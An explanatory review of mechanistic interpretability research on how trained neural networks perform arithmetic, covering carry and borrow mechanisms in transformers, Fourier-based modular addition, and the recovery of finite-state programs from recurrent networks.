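# Unsupervised discovery of arithmetic algorithms inside neural networks

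## What would it mean to find an arithmetic algorithm without being told what to look for?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs match the examples it receives. Nobody writes down the steps that the trained network follows. A network trained on sums learns some procedure for adding, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, try to work out what that procedure is.

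Most research on how neural networks do arithmetic begins with an idea of what to find. People know how to carry a one, so they look for a part of the network that does this, and in small networks they have found such parts. An unsupervised method receives only the network and a set of inputs, with no labels for intermediate quantities such as the carry and no proposed algorithm. The question is whether it can still find the carry.

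### Carry, borrow and cascade

To add 47 and 38 by hand, we first add the units digits, which total 15, so we write 5 and pass a 1, called the carry, to the tens column. The tens column then totals 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 85. The carry is 1 when a column totals 10 or more (2 or more in binary) and 0 otherwise. It is never larger than 1, because even 9 + 9 with an incoming 1 makes only 19.

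In 52 − 27, the units digit 2 is smaller than 7, so we take a 1 from the tens column. That 1 is worth ten units, which gives 12 − 7 = 5 in the units column. The tens column is then 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, so the answer is 25. The 1 taken from the next column is called the borrow.

In 555 + 448, the units total 13, so a carry goes to the tens. The tens digits total only 9, which would not produce a carry, but the incoming carry raises the total to 10. The same thing happens in the hundreds, and the answer is 1003. A carry or borrow that passes through several columns in a row is a cascade. If the final 8 were a 4, the answer would be 999, so changing one digit at the far right changes every digit of the answer and its length. Borrows cascade through columns where the two digits are equal, as in the tens column of 552 − 257. The resolved carry is the final carry into a column, after counting every lower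 column. For the hundreds column of 555 + 448 it is 1, although the tens digits alone total less than 10.

Cascades are easy to overlook because people start adding from the units. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, instead produces text from left to right, one token at a time, and cannot go back and change a token. (A token is a small chunk of text, and in small arithmetic models it is a single digit or symbol.) The first answer digit has to be 1 after "555+448=" but 9 after "555+444=", or a padding 0 in models that write answers at a fixed width. The network therefore has to work out the whole cascade, from the units up, before it writes any of the answer.

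A network that adds numbers written in the usual order has little time to work out the carries. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer network on five-digit sums and noted that it sees the full question only at the "=" sign, one token before the first answer digit. Their network handled 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but was unreliable on 445 + 555, where it passes through two. Feeding the numbers in units first avoids this problem, and Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, list that approach among earlier work.

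### The parts of a transformer

Weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from those weights on one particular input, so they change with every question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer as a stack of layers whose parts all read from and add to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after two layers is a plain sum:

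h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

Here h₀ is the encoded token, and each other term is what one block of the network added. Each attention block (Attn) consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every position it has access to, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each position separately. They multiply the stream by one matrix of weights, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply the result by another matrix.

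In "47+38=", the 7 and the 8 sit at different positions. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the model needs them to bring the two digits together and to bring each carry to the column it belongs to.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether there is a carry into the tens. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no chosen property. It finds the directions along which activations vary most, so that a researcher can plot the activations along them and look for clusters. Ablation means removing or blanking part of the network to see whether the output changes.

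An interchange intervention replaces an activation on one input with its value on another, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose a researcher suspects that some activation holds the carry into the tens. She runs the network on 47 + 38, which has that carry, and saves the activation. Then she runs it on 41 + 38, which has no carry, and inserts the saved value. If the activation holds the carry and nothing else, the network should now answer 89 instead of 79, because the carry algorithm gives 89 when the carry is set to 1.

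### What counts as an algorithm inside a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes trained weights as implementing a "neural algorithm", a series of steps that transforms activations until they yield an output. Finding such an algorithm means being able to state its intermediate quantities, the parts of the network that compute them, and the order in which they combine. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) gives this kind of account for small two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The attention in the second layer then determines which columns need a carried one, and the last MLP adds it.

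Correct answers alone don't show how a network adds. A network could get every two-digit sum right by looking it up in a stored table of 10,000 entries, without ever computing a carry. Such a table is implausible for longer numbers, because there are 10 billion five-digit addition questions and the networks that Quirke, Neo and Barez trained have about 10 million weights. Those networks must therefore compute something, but the size of the problem doesn't show what.

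Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that two networks can learn very different algorithms for the same task. The task was addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They trained two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with its attention held constant, and both learned to place the 59 numbers around a circle. The network with ordinary attention added the two numbers' angles. The other found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and used the slice of the circle it fell in to get the answer.

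The scores behind the answers distinguished the two procedures, which a list of right answers would not have done. In the midpoint network, the score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, because two points on opposite sides of a circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet. Angle addition does not have this problem. Small changes to the set-up could switch a network from one procedure to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the midpoint procedure side by side.

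A probe can easily read a quantity from a network's activations even when the output does not depend on it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) distinguishes whether a network solves a task, whether it represents a quantity, and whether it uses that quantity to produce the answer. Finding an algorithm requires showing that the network uses the quantity.

### Degrees of supervision

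Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into two approaches. Researchers either take a network apart and then ask what each piece does, or start with a concept and look for the piece that matches it. For arithmetic, a finer scale is useful, based on what the researcher gives the method at the start.

| The researcher supplies | Typical methods | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the carry on each input | Linear probes, distributed alignment search | A location or direction that matches the carry |
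| A proposed algorithm | Interchange interventions, searches for parts that fit | Support for the proposal, or a failed test |
| A task and a score | Automatic circuit search | The parts and connections on which the score depends |
| The network and its inputs | Clustering, sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition | Unnamed groups, directions or pieces of weights |

Methods in the first row can produce very clean results. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) built three sets of three-digit sums, one each for carries at the units, tens and hundreds, and balanced each set between carry and no carry. Probes trained on a language model's activations began to improve around layer 14 and were close to 100% accurate by layer 19, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the carry. But Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes find only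 concepts someone was already looking for, and that they detect correlation rather than causation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) addresses the correlation problem by training a rotation of the activations until swapping one portion of them between two inputs changes the output as swapping the carry would. To train it, a researcher still has to specify the carry for each input.

Researchers who start with a proposed algorithm can test for a whole set of quantities together, and for the order in which they appear. Quirke, Neo and Barez searched each network for a part to fill every role in their algorithm at every digit position. A candidate had to attend to the right digits, sit at a valid position and come after the parts it depends on. They then ablated it to confirm its effect. Their six-digit model alone had to satisfy more than 30 constraints. The boundary between testing a known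 algorithm and discovering one is blurred here, because by their account the algorithm came from earlier inspection of the same family of networks, using attention patterns, ablations and PCA plots. They then searched only for the roles in that algorithm.

Automatic circuit search requires less guidance, since nobody has to specify carries in advance. Barez and colleagues describe one version, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which starts at the network's output and works backwards through its connections. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from a reference input, usually a corrupted version of the original, and deletes the connection if the task score changes by less than a set threshold. The result shows which connections matter but not what information they pass along, so a person still has to work that out. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability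 methods, treats the two problems separately, with one track for locating the parts that matter to a task and another for matching activations to a named variable.

The methods in the last row don't use even the score. Clustering groups inputs with similar activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Parameter decomposition works on weights instead of activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces that sum to the original, so that each input needs only a few of them. PCA also belongs in this row, but unlike an SAE, it can't return more directions than an activation has dimensions. These methods optimize for goals such as accurate reconstruction and using few components, and none of their objectives mentions a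 carry.

Barez and colleagues report that, where labels exist, supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. But supervised methods cannot discover a feature that nobody has described. The table is therefore not a ranking from worse to better.

### Where supervision comes back in

Even the last row of the table involves more human guidance than it appears to, partly because people name the results. An unsupervised method returns group 7 or direction 212, and a person then looks at the inputs that go with it and writes a label. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people project familiar concepts onto networks at this stage, and that inspecting the strongest examples often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

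A similar mistake is possible in column arithmetic. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers with random digits, and a method finds a part of it that is active whenever the tens digits alone total 10 or more. A researcher would want to call this part the carry into the hundreds. But the true carry also occurs when the tens digits total exactly 9 (10 of the 100 possible pairs) and the units produce a carry (45 of the 100). The part misses these cases, which make up only 4.5% of questions. It therefore matches the true carry on 95.5% of questions, even though it has no information about carries that pass from the units through the tens.

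Prior knowledge can also enter through the choice of inputs, as the same sum shows. A random sample contains few questions that separate the two readings. A researcher has to know that cascades matter in order to add more, and doing so puts part of the algorithm into the data. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that interpretability results generally depend on the choice of inputs. In one experiment on the language model BERT, people gave the same activation direction dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked a good dictionary entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. Circuit search depends on the choice of inputs even more plainly, because a person assembles the examples that define the "task".

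An unsupervised result on arithmetic is most convincing when the researcher chose the inputs without the carry in mind and based the label on a test that could have failed.

### Why use arithmetic as the test

Researchers could try these methods on any network, but the results are easier to check on arithmetic. As Darade and Thorat point out, people can rarely specify language and vision tasks precisely enough to write down a candidate algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right thing. Quirke, Neo and Barez call addition and subtraction a "controlled, exactly-solvable testbed". Researchers can calculate every correct answer, and they know at least one exact algorithm in full, the one taught in school. They can therefore compute the true carry at every column of every input, withhold those values from an unsupervised method, and then use them to check what it found.

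Researchers can also generate the hard cases, which are rare in random data. Quirke, Neo and Barez put the deepest class of cascades at about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions. They produced more by changing some digits of one of the two numbers so that the chosen columns summed to 9. Researchers can then test a method's output on exactly the questions where a one-column carry and a resolved carry differ.

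Knowing an exact algorithm for a task doesn't tell us which one a network uses. Sharkey and colleagues note that a person might do modular addition with simple carries, while a small transformer solved it with a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. If an unsupervised method finds nothing that resembles a carry, the method may have missed it, or the network may never have computed one. Testing the method on networks with a known algorithm helps to separate these possibilities. Researchers can make such networks by compiling a short program directly into weights, although a compiled network may be tidier than any trained one.

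## Which arithmetic algorithms have researchers found by testing hypotheses?

Researchers have tested proposed algorithms and worked out how several trained networks do arithmetic. These results can be used to check unsupervised methods, because they identify the quantities a good method should find.

Researchers have found two families of algorithm by testing hypotheses. Networks that add long numbers digit by digit use carries. Networks that learn addition modulo some number, such as 100 + 20 = 7 (mod 113), use rotations around a circle and have no equivalent of a carry.

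### Early work on column addition

Quirke and Barez described their one-layer network with three functions of a single column. Base Add gives the last digit of the column's total, Make Carry 1 records whether the total is 10 or more, and Make Sum 9 records whether it is exactly 9, in which case a carry into the column also causes a carry out of it. To produce a middle digit of the answer, one attention head did Base Add in that digit's column, another checked the column to its right for a carry or a total of 9, and the third checked the column after that for a carry.

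Ablation supported the claim about Base Add. On questions that need only this function, removing its head raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The account also explains why the network was unreliable on 445 + 555. The leading 1 of the answer depends on the units, but the heads that produce that digit cover only the three columns to the left of the units. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another one-layer network, split addition into the same three functions, and again found heads that each covered only three neighbouring digits.

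Kruthoff's two-layer networks added three-digit numbers without errors, and ablation supported the claim that attention determines where to carry and the final MLP adds the carried one. With the final MLP removed, the networks still got 90 to 96% of the digits right in sums without carries. Where a digit needed a carried one, accuracy fell to 14% or less, and nearly every wrong digit was one too small. When one attention head in the second layer was ablated instead, the networks still added every carry that was due, but in sums without carries they wrongly added one to about half of the hundreds digits and 69% of the tens digits. Kruthoff notes that "algorithm" is a slightly generous word here, since the networks needed some further training before they could add longer numbers.

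### Carry and borrow as small sub-tasks

Quirke and colleagues later trained deeper networks that get long cascades right, and described what they found as an exact algorithm. Dₙ and D′ₙ are the two digits in column n, counting from 0 at the units. "Mod" means modulo, and U means "uncertain".

| Quantity | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Digit from this column alone | SAₙ = (Dₙ + D′ₙ) mod 10 | MDₙ = (Dₙ − D′ₙ) mod 10 |
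| Carry or borrow from this column alone | STₙ = 0 if the digits total 8 or less, 1 if they total 10 or more, U if they total 9 | MBₙ = 0 if Dₙ > D′ₙ, 1 if Dₙ < D′ₙ, U if they are equal |
| Resolved carry or borrow into the next column | SVₙ | MVₙ |
| Digit when the answer is negative | none | NDₙ = (D′ₙ − Dₙ) mod 10 |

No carry can enter the units column, so a total of 9 there counts as 0, and so do equal digits in subtraction.

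A rule called TriAdd resolves each column's carry by combining the column's own value with the resolved carry from the column to its right. TriAdd(X, Y) equals Y if X is U, and equals X otherwise. The resolved carry out of the units column is SV₀ = ST₀, and for every later column SVₙ = TriAdd(STₙ, SVₙ₋₁). The carry out of a column therefore depends on the carry into it only when the column totals 9, which is the case U marks. The answer digit in column n is (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10.

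Here is 555 + 448 again:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| ST | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 9 + 1 → 0 | 9 + 1 → 0 | 3 |

The resolved carry out of the hundreds is 1, so the first digit of the answer is 1 and the answer is 1003.

A transformer receives the hundreds first, but the U value lets it start working out the carries before it has seen the units. In 555+448, the first 4 leaves the hundreds column uncertain. The next 4 leaves the tens uncertain too, so the two columns together still give U. The final 8 makes the units carry, which resolves both columns to 1, whereas a final 4 would have resolved both to 0. Quirke and colleagues wrote the algorithm as an ordinary program, which made no errors on a million additions.

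Subtraction works the same way unless the answer is negative. In 325 − 129, the units need a borrow (5 < 9), the tens are uncertain (2 = 2) and the hundreds don't need one (3 > 1). The units' borrow changes the tens digit from 0 to 9, so the tens need a borrow too, which changes the hundreds digit from 2 to 1. The answer is 196. In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain and the units need a borrow, so there is a borrow out of the top column, which only happens when the second number is larger. The network then has to write a minus sign and use the ND digits, which gives −004. Because the sign comes first, the network again has to work out all the borrows before it writes anything.

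### Evidence that the networks use these quantities

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small models, 16 on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. They tested each on a million questions, and 29 models got fewer than 10 wrong. Only 2 of the 7 subtraction-only models were that accurate, so the evidence about borrows comes mainly from the models trained on both.

In all 27 accurate addition and mixed models, their automated search found the same basic structure, with a part for every required sub-task. But which heads did a given job differed between models, and in some models two heads shared one job. Some models also computed the plain yes-or-no carry for a column, although ST makes it unnecessary.

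A network with many parts may contain something that fits each hypothesized role by chance, so Quirke and colleagues checked whether the parts they had found were enough to do the sums. They counted each attention head or MLP block at one token position as a node. In a five-digit addition model, their search had marked 48 of 152 nodes as useful. When they kept those 48 and replaced the output of each remaining node with its average, the model retained 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept random sets of 48 nodes instead, it retained 0%. On a harsher test, which replaces the remaining nodes' outputs with values sampled from other questions, the model retained 62% with the 48 marked nodes, so the search probably missed some parts that help.

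For four of the models, with six or eight digits, they also ran interchange interventions on the resolved carry. Swapping in activations from a question where only the deciding carry differed changed exactly the affected answer digit, while swapping between questions with the same carry did not change it. The network then combines the resolved carry with the digit sum at the position where it produces the answer. When Quirke and colleagues moved this carry input gradually from one value to the other, the output switched at a threshold. In effect, the network treats the carry as a yes-or-no quantity at this point, even though the activation that holds it is continuous.

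No single node was necessary for any of this. Several heads bring the resolved carry to the answer position, and if one is ablated, the others make up for it. Ablating all the nodes with the same role does cause failures, and the difference in effect between ablating one node and ablating the whole group grows with the number of digits.

The networks also resolve carries later than the written algorithm, which has every carry ready by the "=" sign. Each column's own carry appears early, but linear probes found the resolved carry only when the network was about to write the digit that needs it. The delay was two tokens in the five- and six-digit models and three tokens in the eight-digit ones. An unsupervised method would have to examine the answer positions as well as the question to find the resolved carry. Quirke and colleagues show how the carry reaches the answer, but not that any single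 head picks out the column that decides it. They also acknowledge that the activations for carry and no carry lie close together in models with ten or more digits.

### Carry and borrow in the same network

The mixed models use many of the same parts for addition and subtraction. Quirke and colleagues started some of these models from the weights of an accurate addition model and then trained them on both operations. One of these used 96 nodes after training, 48 of them from the addition model. Addition used 42 of those 48 nodes, subtraction with a positive answer used 40, and subtraction with a negative answer used 29. Heads that had computed only SA typically came to compute MD and ND as well, and heads that had handled carries also came to handle borrows. Models trained on both operations from scratch shared parts in the same way.

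The carry and the borrow have separate directions in the activations. In one six-digit model, the two kinds of subtraction stored the resolved borrow along nearly the same direction (cosine about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The addition carry's direction was nearly perpendicular to that one (about 0.21). An unsupervised method that returns directions could separate the carry from the borrow, while one that returns whole heads would mix them.

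Subtraction also exposed a weakness in the search. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the nodes on their map of the six-digit mixed model, addition retained 0.89 of its accuracy, but subtraction retained only about 0.5 when the answer was positive and 0.37 when it was negative. The map was missing attention heads in the last layer that bring the resolved borrow to the answer digits. The search had ablated nodes one at a time, and because these heads could compensate for one another, none had seemed important enough to be labeled correctly. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction back to at least 0.94, whereas restoring random nodes made little difference until about 80 were restored. Swapping the output of the whole group changed the answer digit every time, while swapping any single head's output did almost nothing. In the eight-digit model, one head was mainly responsible for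 bringing the borrow to the answer digits, so redundancy isn't a fixed feature of the algorithm. Each of these results comes from a single trained model, but they show how a careful supervised search can miss part of a working borrow mechanism. The same redundancy could also cause problems for methods that split up a network's weights.

### Carries larger than 1

The carry in multiplication can be much larger than 1. In 99 × 99, the units column gives 81, so we write 1 and carry 8. The tens column gives 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so we write 0 and carry 17. The hundreds column gives 81 + 17 = 98, so we write 8 and carry 9, and the answer is 9801.

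Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. The carry reached 30 in their data. The best of three networks trained with a space between digits got 89% of products exactly right, compared with 1% for a network trained without spaces. Each space plausibly helps by giving the network a position with no digit of its own to represent, where it can prepare the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues trained only one network without spaces and have not yet tested this explanation against others.

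Satariyan and colleagues ran PCA on the activations at these spaces and found that, after the fourth of the six layers, the points formed rings. When they coloured the points by the true carry into the column, the carry increased around the ring, like the numbers on a dial. After the last layer the ring was gone, and the points were grouped by the answer digit. PCA needs no labels, but the carry still guided this analysis, because the researchers sorted the questions by how many carries they contained and used the true carry to interpret the ring.

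To test whether the network uses the ring, they ran interchange interventions at the spaces, replacing the activations with those from questions that had a different carry. An answer digit depends on both the carry and the column's own sum of products, so to avoid changing both, they paired each question with one whose column sum was as close as possible. The sums matched exactly in 90 to 96% of cases. For one column, matched swaps in every layer produced the digit that the new carry implies in 85 to 95% of cases. Inserting the average activation of an unmatched group did so in only about 10%.

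These figures are good evidence for matching but weaker evidence about where the network holds the carry. They include a swap after the last layer, where the activation at the space already fixes the answer, so success is guaranteed. Satariyan and colleagues got stronger evidence from the thousands column by swapping a single activation after one layer at a time. The digit followed the new carry in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth, when the last layer could still draw on the rest of the sequence. From the third layer onwards, swaps at any other position had almost no effect. The researchers also varied the size of the carry difference, and the thousands digit shifted by the expected amount in 95 to 100% of cases.

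The next column to the left behaved differently. Swapping the activation at its own space had no effect until after the fifth layer, where it changed the digit in only 15% of cases. One or two layers earlier, a swap at the neighbouring space changed the digit in 36 to 39% of cases. The network seems to compute this carry at the neighbouring space first and then move it to the column's own space. The experiment cannot show whether the activation holds the carry or the column's total with the carry already added, because the paired questions share a column sum and a swap would have the same effect either way.

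An unsupervised method that found one direction for "carry" would describe the addition networks fairly well but this network badly, because its carry takes up to 31 values arranged on a curve.

### Modular addition without a carry

In modular addition, the network usually receives each number as a single token, so there are no columns of digits to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the unseen pairs right, a delayed jump known as grokking.

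Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number a on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round k times, so a sits at the angle 2πka/113. With w = 2πk/113, the network stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs, which amounts to the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

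and its counterpart for the sine. This adds the two angles. The output layer then scores every possible answer c by

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is 113 and the sum runs over the frequencies that the network uses, each with its own weight. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer the cosines disagree and partly cancel.

The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

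The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. Nanda and colleagues then tested the algorithm directly. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the error on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

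Going all the way around a circle brings you back to the start, so this procedure doesn't need to check whether a + b has reached 113, as a person would before subtracting 113. It also has no step resembling a carry.

Zhong and colleagues named this angle addition the Clock, and gave the name Pizza to the procedure based on midpoints. In formulas, the two differ by one factor. The Pizza score on a circle is

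|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the Clock score is the second cosine alone. The extra factor is close to 0 when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which is where the midpoint method breaks down. In their constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from one circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also used this network to show why several circles help. With one circle it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%, because each circle fails on different pairs.

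Later work disputes whether Clock and Pizza are two separate algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on each group. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, and two components explained more than 99% of the variation. Adding two points on a circle produces this disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock form is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and argues that all these networks approximate one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisions.

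Part of the disagreement comes from what each side compares. Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the final scores and how they respond to the inputs, which differ between the two networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the shape of the internal activations. An unsupervised method might well group the two networks together if it used only activations, and might separate them if it used their outputs.

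### Why training finds rotations

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain theoretically why networks arrive at circles. They studied networks with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. At the start of training, each neuron's weights are random, so they mix all the frequencies. Every frequency then grows, but at a different speed. The one that starts large, and whose input and output waves are already nearly in step, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. The researchers compare this to a lottery whose tickets are drawn at the start of training.

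A single neuron's output contains the useful term cos(w(a + b − c)) and some unwanted ones. When many neurons share a frequency and their waves start at evenly spread angles, the unwanted terms mostly cancel. In the idealised network that He and colleagues analyse, the combined output has a peak at the right answer and half-height peaks at 2a and 2b.

They also replaced the neurons' nonlinear function, ReLU, after training. ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced it with squaring, but fell to 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers, when they used a linear function. Squaring works because the square of a sum of two waves includes their product, and the product of two cosines includes the cosine of the summed angles.

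A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends the result from modular addition to any finite group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining two members, such as the shuffles of a deck of cards. Groups have building blocks, called irreducible representations, that play the role frequencies play in modular addition. The paper proves that, from random starting weights, each neuron settles on a single building block with probability one, assuming that neurons square their input and that the network trains on the complete table of answers.

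Training does not force every neuron onto one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that in a network with one ReLU neuron, for some range of starting weights, training permanently switches the neuron off. Its frozen weights are then spread over several frequencies, and in the simplest case over all of them equally. One neuron could never solve the task, so this doesn't contradict what larger networks do, but a method that assumed every neuron settles on one frequency would be wrong about neurons like this.

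Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that these explanations presuppose the answer by analysing the weights in terms of frequencies from the outset. They begin with statistics of the training data instead. For each value of the first number a, the table linking the second number b to the answer is a cyclic shift by a. All these shifts share a set of basic patterns, the waves, which a shift only multiplies by a constant. Wang and colleagues show that, for small starting weights, each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, acts as a threshold, so only neurons with a frequency that grows fast enough survive. A researcher could therefore compute which basis to use from the data alone, before training anything, which is close to what an unsupervised method needs.

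Networks that learn the same algorithm can use very different numbers of neurons for it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, and checks ruled out the Pizza variant. (These networks receive the two numbers as separate inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a shape other than the disc in networks of that kind.) With a standard rule, the algorithm occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues adjusted training so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, it occupied the equivalent of about 254. The two versions had similar accuracy, at 99.8% and 97.6%. An unsupervised method that finds more parts in one network than in another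 has therefore not necessarily found a different algorithm.

### What a search for carries would miss

Quirke and colleagues' search would find nothing in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, because SA, ST and SV apply to columns of digits and that network has none. A researcher who relied on the search might conclude that the network has no clear algorithm, but an unsupervised method might still find the circles.

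*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication use a clock algorithm that adds exponents. Modulo a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Earlier studies examined these networks with the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition, and saw a dense mixture of frequencies. Multiplication therefore seemed to use a different and less interpretable algorithm than addition. The mixture was an artefact of the transform, and with one that follows the exponents, the networks' weights use only a few frequencies.

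The two families can also occur together. SA, the digit sum modulo 10, is a modular addition, and its formula leaves open how a network computes it. In the multiplication networks of Satariyan and colleagues, training arranged the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle, as in the modular networks. A network could use rotations to find each digit and carries to connect the columns, and a search for carries alone would miss the rotations.

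## Can clustering a network's internal states reveal the carry?

Clustering can reveal the carry in small recurrent networks. Researchers trained a network on binary addition, grouped its internal states without mentioning a carry, and recovered a short program that used a carry. A network that adds one column at a time, starting from the units, must track the carry to get every sum right. Finding the carry is therefore a good test of the method, but it gives little evidence about what the network could have done instead.

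### Recurrent networks as finite-state machines

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one step at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at each step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input at step i, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small networks. For addition, xᵢ contains the two digits of column i, counting from the units, and yᵢ is that column's answer digit. Only the hidden state passes from one column to the next.

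Like an RNN, a finite-state machine moves from state to state as it reads, but it has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. If an RNN's hidden states fall into tight clusters, and the same input always sends every point in one cluster to the same next cluster, then the clusters are the states of a finite-state machine. A researcher can write down its table by running the network.

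Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, credit the idea of clustering a network's internal states to work by Giles and colleagues from 1991 and 1992. They also cite Casey's 1996 proof that an RNN that robustly learns a language recognisable by a finite-state machine must organise its hidden states to match the machine. The experiments in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), which included addition, found that when noise was added to the recurrent neurons during training, the hidden states jumped from cluster to cluster like the states of such a machine. In an addition network, only one neuron fed back into the recurrent layer, so all the network's information about earlier columns had to pass through that neuron.

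### From a network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process, from training a network to writing a program, in *Opening the AI black box*. They called their method MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis.

MIPS first searches for the simplest network that can do the task. Five whole numbers describe each candidate: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. This gives about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks from simplest to most complex. It trains five networks for each candidate it tries, moving to more complex candidates until one network gets every example in a test batch right. It then searches back down for the simplest candidate that succeeds. For binary addition, it found a network with a hidden state of two numbers and a single nonlinear layer of four neurons.

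The trained weights usually look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. One network might store a carry as 0 or 1, and another might store it as 3 or 7 and undo the change when it uses the value. More generally, anyone can multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix A without changing the answers, as long as they adjust the surrounding weights to match:

W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, U → UA⁻¹

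W updates the hidden state, V reads the input, and U reads the hidden state to produce the output. Different weights can give the same outputs, so MIPS chooses a simpler version of the network. It rescales the hidden states, then makes W as nearly diagonal as it can, so that the dimensions interact as little as possible. It then simplifies V as far as the remaining freedom allows, removes constants that have no lasting effect, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. These steps can make the extracted program much simpler. For the task of adding the last five numbers, the program extracted without them has complicated updates with constants such as 190 and 480, while the program extracted with them stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

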